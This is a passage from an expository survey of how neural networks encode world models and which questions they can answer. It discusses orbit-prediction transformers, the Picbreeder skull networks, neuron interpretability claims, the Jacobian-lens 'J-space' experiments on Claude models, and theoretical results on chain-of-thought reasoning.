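In these data the sun always had the same mass, so the current position determines the acceleration, and two successive positions in principle determine the whole ellipse. Both models therefore had the information for both sets of quantities, but training made different quantities easy to read from each model. The Keplerian model also predicted orbits better, because fitting a curve to 100 points averages out the noise. Someone who chose the model with the lower prediction error would have chosen the one with less explicit forces.

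This experiment shows that a small change in design can determine the format, but it doesn't show that the Newtonian model could answer new questions. Liu and colleagues did not change the sun's mass or alter the force inside the network to see whether the predictions changed accordingly. They only speculate that a mechanistic model would do better in situations unlike those in training. They also knew which law they wanted the model to learn, and limiting the context to two positions builds in one of that law's main properties.

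### Physical targets and better forecasts

If the force is missing from a representation, one could simply train the model to report it. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried this with models that still used position tokens. During training, an extra output had to predict a physical quantity from the model's activations. The researchers did not use this output when the model made forecasts, so it could help only by changing the rest of the network. They also tested models that predict positions relative to the star, with or without a *pairwise adapter*, a small network that suggests each body's next step from the distances and relative motions of the others. Each model saw 32 positions and continued the orbit for 128 more:

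| Model | Mean squared error (AU²), three training runs |
|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.08 ± 1.64 |
| With angular momentum as an extra target | 0.14 ± 0.07 |
| With force as an extra target | 4.88 ± 6.28 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 ± 0.09 |
| Relative positions with pairwise adapter | 0.06 ± 0.03 |

Angular momentum, which combines a planet's mass with how fast it sweeps around its star, stays constant along an orbit. Using it as a training target improved the forecasts in all three runs. Using force, which is central to Newton's explanation, made them worse on average. The results varied too much between runs to prove that training on force is harmful, but they give no reason to expect a benefit. It is also unclear whether angular momentum helped because it is constant. In a later comparison with a similar target that varies along the orbit, it gave better forecasts in only three of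 five runs.

Better forecasts did not make the physics easier to recover from the models' activations. The pairwise adapter cut the forecast error by about two thirds, but with or without it, a linear probe recovered the acceleration hardly better than always guessing zero. Christou and colleagues had trained these models on single-planet systems, and the adapter's advantage vanished when they added planets. With four planets, the mean squared error was about 50,000 AU² with the adapter, 104 without it, and 97 when assuming that the planets don't move.

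In a separate set of experiments, the model made its forecasts with learned equations of motion. An encoder estimated a pendulum's angle and speed from two images, and the equations calculated every later state. The average error in the angle over 400 steps was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a model that predicted image features. Changing the colour of the pendulum's bob raised the error from 0.22 to 0.90. The equations were still correct for the new pendulum, but the encoder no longer gave them a good starting state.

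### One skull from two networks

Orbit models are too complicated for anyone to inspect their whole behaviour at once. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks simple enough to inspect in full. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activations across all positions also form a picture.

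Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred a network that draws a skull. They chose their favourite pictures from 15 at a time, and the program produced mutated offspring of the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it to draw the same skull in the usual way, by gradually reducing its errors. The two pictures are practically identical.

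The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. Most changes leave the skull recognisable, and usually symmetrical. In the trained copy, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to a part of a face. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the evolved network and later neurons build on it, while the trained copy has no symmetrical pattern until its output.

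Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because information about one thing, such as the shape that both halves of the skull share, is split into disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other, so no weight changes the mouth alone. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and represents independent things separately. The *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, including in large models. Kumar and colleagues expect this to harm creativity, further learning, and generalisation where training data are sparse.

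They attribute the difference largely to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a face, so the skull inherited its symmetry. The copy was trained directly on the final picture. Picbreeder's selection process may also matter. Visitors saw mutated versions of the network at every step, so a network whose small changes gave sensible pictures was more likely to leave descendants. In effect, Picbreeder trained its networks to answer the question "What would a slightly different picture look like?", and the copy had no such training. On this reading, the skulls are strong evidence for the premise about training, but weaker evidence on whether ordinary training is at fault.

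It is much harder to establish whether large models also lack reusable structure. Training on one skull doesn't require a network to learn that skulls in general are symmetrical, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation. Their behavioural evidence from language models is suggestive at best. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but gave 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, as would be expected if it had separate procedures for counting stationery and animals. GPT-4 gets both right, but it could have either a single procedure or a good one for every case. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these possibilities, just as the two skull networks produce the same image despite their different internal structure.

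### Do good formats arise by themselves?

Kumar and colleagues argued against what they call representational optimism, the hope that good representations develop on their own as models and datasets grow. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a well-known version of this idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They argued that networks with different designs, data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For evidence, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to image models, then compared which items each network placed close together. The language models that were better at predicting text matched the image models more closely.

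Later tests have narrowed the claim. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that widely used similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about close neighbours remained.

When two networks agree on which items are similar, that is a good sign for new questions where similar items have similar answers, such as what kind of animal a picture shows. Agreement helps less when the answer depends on a difference between similar items, because both networks can discard that difference and still agree. It also doesn't show how a network computes its answers. Two orbit models could agree on which orbits are alike even if one uses ellipses and the other uses forces.

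In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata challenges the picture of messy networks more directly. He argues that researchers misread the evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. The most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape found in both. He retrained InceptionV1 with some later design improvements and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's response) have one main job. He calls the essay a working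 hypothesis and warns that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its expert layers at each step, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what each neuron does, which were enough to distinguish random text from passages in which the neuron would fire, with 95% accuracy.

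Reactions to the essay were mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed more neurons at each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so someone tracing a single prediction would have more neurons to examine.

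For new questions, the main difficulty is that a network can have readable neurons and still be fractured. Suppose a model has one set of neurons for counting stationery and another for counting animals. Each neuron would have one clear job and a short, accurate description, but getting better at counting pencils would not help the model count chickens. If Cammarata is right, his findings are much stronger evidence against entanglement than against fracture. Researchers also base their descriptions on the inputs they happened to test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that a main reason for studying the insides of models was to anticipate how they would behave outside the training data.

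### What a capable agent must have learned

The strongest formal argument on the optimistic side concerns agents that pursue many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action, and they don't change over time. A goal may have up to n steps, which the agent must complete in order, and it may offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or alert an engineer". For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

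From such an agent's choices alone, an outside procedure can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The procedure offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose a robot pushes a door n times, and each push opens it with probability P. The robot is told to make the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot picks the more likely one. As k increases, its choice switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near k = nP, so dividing k at the switch by n gives an estimate of P.

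With δ = 0.1, n = 101 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.07. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, five times the probability. Richens and colleagues therefore note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may not have learned rare transitions at all. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

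The theorem shows that the agent has the information needed to answer questions about common transitions, which rules out one of the three possible causes of a wrong answer to them. It doesn't show what format that information is in. The procedure extracts the model of the environment from the agent's behaviour by offering the agent one pair of goals after another, and the weights behind that behaviour could be as fractured as those of the trained skull network. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent itself could use the information to answer other kinds of questions, such as those about forces.

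The theorem also assumes that an agent is competent at a wide range of goals that take many steps, which a narrowly trained system is not. Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails without this assumption. If an agent is perfect at every goal it can reach with its next action but has no guaranteed skill at anything longer, its choices don't usefully narrow down the transition probabilities. Long, varied goals force an agent to learn how its environment works because they include many of the questions that somebody might ask about it. Learning only to predict a planet's next position involves very few of those questions.

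## What a language model can report and reason with

A language model can use a piece of information in one process but not in another. For example, a model that continues a text set in lines of equal width has to track the length of each line, but it may be unable to state that length or do arithmetic with it. Placing line breaks and answering questions may involve different parts of the network, and each part is limited in what information it can use.

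In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose that the models keep a small part of their information in a shared format, which they use to answer questions about it and reason with it, while most processing happens outside that format. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised brain processes work separately and a small common store makes selected information available to all of them. The theory is about consciousness, but the experiments test only which processes can use which information.

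### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* looks for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word at some point, even if it isn't about to say it. Building and using the lens takes four steps:

1. Take *h*, the running vector at one layer and one position in a text. A small change to *h* alters the final-layer vectors at that position and at all later ones. For small changes the effect is nearly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it.
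2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts to get one matrix *J* for each layer. The Jacobian of a single text also reflects what that text happens to need. The average keeps the effects that a change to *h* usually has.
3. A model's last step multiplies the final vector by a matrix *W*, which has one row per token, to give every token a score. The product *WJ* also has one row per token. The row for "spider" is the *lens vector* for "spider" at that layer.
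4. To read an activation, compute the scores W · norm(J·h), where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and list the tokens that score highest.

The lens is in effect a large set of linear readers, one for each token, that don't need training on labelled examples. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but halfway through the word "crookedly" the lens gave "nine" in some of the middle layers, "seven" in later ones, and the rest of the word, "edly", in the last few. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens usually gives only noise.

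A vocabulary has more tokens than the model's vectors have dimensions, so sums of lens vectors can produce practically any activation. To get a narrower category, Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of all points that are sums of only a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Every activation then splits into two parts:

h = nearest point in the J-space + remainder

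The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

A *swap* tests whether the model depends on what the lens finds. Suppose an activation has a coordinate of 3 along the lens vector for "spider" and 0.5 along the one for "ant". The swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" names neither animal. The model normally answers 8, but after the swap it answered 6.

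### One concept in two parts

In a simpler test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. It named soccer, and after a swap it named rugby. This isn't surprising, because the lens selects vectors for their effect on what the model says. It's less clear whether the rest of the model's representation of soccer would work just as well.

To find out, Gurnee and colleagues needed a representation of each concept that didn't come from the lens. For soccer, for example, they recorded the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of such a vector accounted for only 6–7% of its variance. They then repeated the naming test, swapping either the J-space parts of two concepts' vectors or the remaining parts.

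They did the same for two-step questions like the one about the spider. They averaged the activations from several prompts that implied the same unstated concept, then subtracted the average over all concepts. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance.

| What the swap exchanged | Naming an item: target in the top five answers | Two-step question: target is the top answer |
|---|---|---|
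| Lens vectors of the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space parts | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is there because a change to the remainder can cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. Holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values blocks that route and removes most of the remainder's effect.

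The naming test made every change the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so equal scaling made it nearly four times larger relative to the remainder than it normally is. The 59% and 5% therefore compare how strongly the model responds to equal changes to the two parts, not how much each part contributes when the model runs without intervention.

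The two-step result is more informative, because the definition of the lens doesn't involve reasoning. The model apparently uses the animal before it has computed the number, since swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the animal swap worked only because the lens vector for "spider" contained a little of the vector for "8", so that the swap put in a little "6", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

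On a set of 50 two-step questions, swapping lens vectors produced the new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens also showed the steps in longer chains. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers.

These results suggest why large models can combine some facts without writing out the intermediate steps. The vector that makes the model likely to say "spider" also works as the input for looking up how many legs a spider has. Models trained on invented facts seemed to lack vectors that worked in both roles.

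### One concept, sixteen questions

If many processes share a format, changing one representation in that format should alter many answers. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts, such as "The capital of France is", that each require a different fact about the same thing. They then swapped the lens vectors for France and China. The same swap changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent.

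The swap acted at every position in the prompt and across a band of layers, so it could have altered several copies of the country's representation at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore goes too far in arguing that the swap could have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy for each kind of question. All the copies would need the same format, though, and a shared format is what matters here.

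The full test asked four questions about each of four categories, which were countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items, giving 12 possible swaps per question and 192 trials in total. The swap produced the right answer for the new item in 76 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. The normal-strength successes were 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words.

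Swaps failed most often when the original item's lens vector was only weakly active beforehand, and activity was weakest for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the shared format, or it may represent them with vectors that differ from those the lens assigns to "three" or "four". The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence that one format serves many questions is strong for countries but much weaker for other things.

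The J-space may reach so many processes because the model's weights amplify and copy lens vectors. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but gave no such boost to the output directions of single neurons. Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, specialise in copying lens vectors from one position to another.

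Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads that did this best and repeated an earlier test. In that test, they had added a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read a message asking whether anyone had planted a thought in its activations. With the heads off, the model named the planted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. In ordinary text, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off randomly chosen heads.

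Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that a method which selects vectors for their effect on future words should be expected to find influential ones. They separate three claims that the word "workspace" can run together:

- some representations are open to report and flexible reasoning;
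- these representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects;
- the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including separate specialised modules that all receive its contents.

They find strong evidence for the first claim and inconclusive evidence for the second. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they have not shown that there are separate modules. The first claim is enough to know which questions a model can answer. The second would matter for predicting when one piece of information pushes out another.

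### How much the J-space holds

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are active at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, consider this high for a limited store, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they suggest that many of the 25 may be different words for aspects of one thing.

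Further experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support this. They gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words the lens ranked in its top 25. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The J-space evidently held the category, which the lens showed as a list of its members, so the readout is not a reliable record of which words the model has read.

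Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether two tasks would compete for space. When asked to concentrate on two concepts while copying a sentence, the model showed almost no interference between them. A concept and a sum interfered more. When one was in the lens's top ten, the other was there too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% when the researchers took the two from separate prompts. The answer to the sum reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the sum to do.

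They also suggested looking for a sudden, all-or-nothing choice between interpretations. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was usually close to one country or the other. Measuring only this later position would still show which country the activation was closer to, but would give little information about how even the blend had been.

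### Writing Spanish and naming Spanish

The best evidence that different processes have access to different information comes from giving the model several tasks that depend on the same fact. In one experiment, the fact was the language of a short passage, which the passage never named. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question that followed the passage. In the other experiment, the fact was the number of characters in a line, and they replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties at every position.

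| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |
| Say how long the line is | 46 | 65 |
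| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with matching line breaks | Breaks at about the right place | No change |

In eight passages in the language experiment and eleven in the other experiment, the model depended on the J-space to name the fact or infer something from it, but not to continue the text.

In the language experiment, the swap covered only the question, so a model that continued in Spanish could have relied on the unaltered activations of the passage. The line-length experiment rules out this kind of reliance because its swap covered the whole prompt, and the model still put the line breaks in the right places.

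The lens readouts also differed between the two experiments. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in every task, including the ones that the swap didn't affect. So a representation can be readable even when the model doesn't use it for the task at hand, as experiments with probes and patching have shown in other models. Numbers almost never appeared while the model was only placing line breaks. In one passage, they appeared at 20 positions when the model was asked for the length, and at even more when it was asked for the first letter.

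The model must already have had the length in some form, since it could break the lines correctly. The question caused it to convert the length into a format that other processes could also use. A model may thus be able to answer a question about information that was not previously in the shared format, if it can convert that information. Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that does this.

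Such conversions can also produce labels that don't match the text. When researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens's ranking. But a linear probe for the programming language, limited to the part of the activations outside the J-space, stayed near its normal value, so the instruction had changed the label without changing the model's underlying encoding of the code. Tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters gave the same result. Text that actually had the imagined property moved the probes by three to six standard deviations.

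Even naming something doesn't depend on the J-space at every layer. One prompt mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked for either the country it described or a country it did *not* describe. After the lens vector for France was removed from the earlier layers of the J-space's range, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the vector from the later layers made "France" less likely in both cases. The early representation seems necessary for withholding the obvious answer, and the late one for giving it.

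A language model can fail to report information it contains, even when asked for it directly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu et al., 2025) compared vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, with the image encoders inside them. On tasks such as judging depth or matching points in two pictures, the complete models did much worse than simple readouts of their own encoders, and sometimes little better than chance. The visual information was still easy to read throughout the models. The main obstacle was that the language component failed to use it, so a better image encoder would not fix the main problem. The readouts had an easier job in one respect, since they were built for each task and did not have to interpret a question in words.

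### What a model can do without its J-space

Swaps change one concept at a time. To measure the J-space's overall effect, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position in a band of layers. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would disturb its reasoning more than its choice of the next word. They compared the altered model's results on a range of tasks with those of the intact model and Haiku 4.5.

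| Effect of removing the J-space | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even over the widest band of layers | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, open trivia questions, analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

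Removing the widest band cut accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written text stored the intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the table as showing that the ablation impairs flexible processing but not automatic processing. The table is also consistent with a simpler distinction, that the ablation impairs tasks where the model has to produce something that isn't in the text it was given, but not tasks where it only has to choose among options or copy. Both multiple-choice questions and open trivia questions test knowledge of facts, but only the trivia scores collapsed. The ablation spared the ten most likely next tokens, which reduces the risk that it simply made words harder to produce, but a sonnet or a summary depends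 on many words that are not yet among those ten.

The finding that automatic tasks survive also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues observe that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, which would make the finding true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space, so one has to run the experiment for each new task to find out.

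### An imperfect lens

The lens has a vector only for concepts that are single tokens. When a question required the unstated idea of photosynthesis, the closest match in the lens was the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant for about 12,700 common words by averaging the activations at the end of short passages that lead up to each word. Using this variant to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, which swapping the first tokens of their names did not do. However, the variant sometimes gives the final answer at layers where the model is still computing an earlier step.

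Even with a complete vocabulary, the lens would produce only a list of words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't record how the three are related, just as adding the vectors for a car, a ball, red and black doesn't record which object is red. The model may well encode such relations in a way that the lens can't detect. Some readouts also make no sense to the researchers, and they don't know whether the lens finds nothing meaningful in the early layers because of how the model works or because the lens fails there.

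These faults affect interventions more than reading, according to Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote another of the invited commentaries. If a lens vector is slightly inaccurate, removing it takes out only part of the concept, and adding more of it also adds more of the error. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. Likewise, if the model can still do a task after lens vectors are removed, it may be relying on whatever the lens missed.

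Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. He and two collaborators also tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 texts to build the lens. That is probably enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that even ten worked nearly as well as 1,000. The outcome was mixed:

| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Outcome |
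|---|---|
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual tasks | Reproduced, for both reading and swapping |
| Intermediate concepts in text with typing errors | Reproduced |
| Holding a concept while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Two-step questions | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
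| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

The result for two-step questions matters most because it bears on whether the model reasons with what the lens finds. Nanda suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. The vector for Paris may be close to the vector for France plus a general direction for capital cities. A model could then work out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them, without a second step. He considers this unlikely for Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept worked at an earlier depth than swapping the answer. He names experimental error and Qwen's weaker abilities as possible causes of the rhyme and arithmetic results.

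*J-Space* (2026) tried the lens on a much smaller open model, Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the lens's top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, and words such as "legs" and "claws" followed in layer 25. The test used one prompt and no swap, so it shows that the lens can find a sensible intermediate concept in a small model, but not that the model uses that concept.

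A model is also limited in what it can report about how it reached an answer. The lens showed 21 and 42 as intermediate results on the way to 49, and a model might be able to name those numbers if asked. But the procedure that turned one into the next may be as inaccessible to it as the steps of recognising a face are to a person. Dehaene and Naccache recall earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

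## Changing the representation through written steps, tools and further training

A system that has trouble with a problem in one format can translate it into another. If it can do this whenever it needs to, its original format may hardly limit it, which would greatly weaken the claim that an encoding constrains which questions a system can answer. A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946 shows why this objection is appealing.

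If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the remaining 62? A program that stores the board as a grid can search for an arrangement by placing dominoes. A domino fits in 108 places, and there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 31 of those places. A well-designed program abandons most of these early, but it can answer "no" only after every attempt has failed.

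If the squares are now coloured in the usual way, the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board.

The colours add no information, because a square's colour depends only on whether its row and column numbers add up to an even number. The solver has reduced the positions of 62 squares to two counts, which are enough to answer this question but not every similar one. For example, removing both neighbours of one corner from a full board, along with two squares of the corner's colour elsewhere, leaves 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner.

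Amarel (1968), in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, studied how the formulation of a problem affects the efficiency of solving it. He thought researchers had to understand this before they could design programs that choose their own representations. One of his examples was a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. If the representation distinguishes each person, there are 128 ways to distribute the people and the boat between the banks, 68 of which obey the rule. UT Austin's *Missionaries and Cannibals Representation* records only the boat's side and the numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first bank. That leaves 32 states, of which 20 obey the rule. The shorter description can't show which missionary crossed first,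 but solving the puzzle doesn't require that information.

The objection is right that a new format can remove an obstacle. A system that re-encodes its problems in effect gains computational power, and theorists have worked out how much language models gain.

### Sequential steps in a transformer

When a transformer answers without writing intermediate steps, a vector in one layer can depend only on vectors in the layers below, so a chain of dependent steps can't be longer than the number of layers. A longer prompt adds positions that the model processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. If the model writes a token before answering, that token becomes input to the first layer, and the next pass can use all the layers again.

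Suppose five cups stand in a row and each of 100 instructions rearranges them. A model that writes down the new order after every instruction only has to apply one instruction at a time, but without those written steps it has to combine all 100 within its layers. It could combine neighbouring pairs of instructions in parallel, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in seven rounds. A longer list would need more rounds, but the number of layers is fixed.

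Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the gain depends on the number of written steps for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most what circuits of fixed depth can compute |
| About log n | At most what a program can compute with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every task for a finite-state machine, and possibly more |
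| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Tracking the order of five cups takes 120 states, one for each possible arrangement.

The upper limits in the table assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results also need small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the positions it selects. No one has proved that one pass can't do everything a finite-state machine can, but this follows from a widely held conjecture about circuits.

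*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead gives every number a fixed precision and rounds after each addition, as real hardware does. A single pass is then even weaker, and on long enough inputs it can't determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The proof of this limit doesn't rely on any conjecture. With T written steps, the model can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. Each token records the output of one gate, and attention retrieves the next gate's inputs. The circuit's wiring is stored in the vectors that mark each position, so the construction uses a different network for each input length.

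Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Models that answered at once were right about 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. To test whether written steps help only by giving the model more to learn from, they trained another version to predict all the intermediate results without reading them back. Only the models that could read their own steps solved the task well.

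Two papers from 2026 bring the theory closer to practice. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses ordinary attention and rounding, but lets the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the text's length. In its construction, a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The paper also covers models that occasionally replace their working with a summary, keeping in view only what the computation still needs. Small transformers trained this way to imitate a standard search procedure solved very hard Sudokus, while models of the same size that kept all their working failed once it passed a certain length.

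*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer can carry out an algorithm in fewer tokens than earlier proofs required. Those proofs had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which has to move along a tape to reach a stored number, so an algorithm of t steps could take about t² tokens. The new construction goes directly to any stored number and needs about t·log²(n + t) tokens, where n is the input length. For a million steps on a short input, ignoring constant factors, that is 400 million tokens instead of a trillion.

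All these theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that transformers are hard to train on finite-state machines, even where their result shows that a network could simulate one.

### Mathematics without the working

If a model relies on its written steps to answer, it should do worse without them. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. The paper proves that if a model's finished reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots or the question again, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. This is because producing the replacement and answering from it take a fixed number of passes, which together form a fixed-depth circuit.

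The researchers tested this on lists of rearrangements of five items, with 60 possible results. Without written steps, the accuracy ceiling for long lists is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Small transformers that wrote out each step solved every length tested, but dropped to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Models trained without steps did well on short lists and failed on long ones, though more layers let them handle longer lists before failing.

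He, Fan and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems from MATH-500 and the AIME, an American competition for school students. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did.

Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, so the losses don't confirm the theorem. Some of the drop may come from asking models to answer in a way they rarely practised. Shuffling the sentences was probably harmless only because a finished solution states its answer somewhere. When the researchers kept just the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. Even so, most of these models' success at competition mathematics in 2026 depended on rewriting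 the problems step by step.

### Reasoning in vectors

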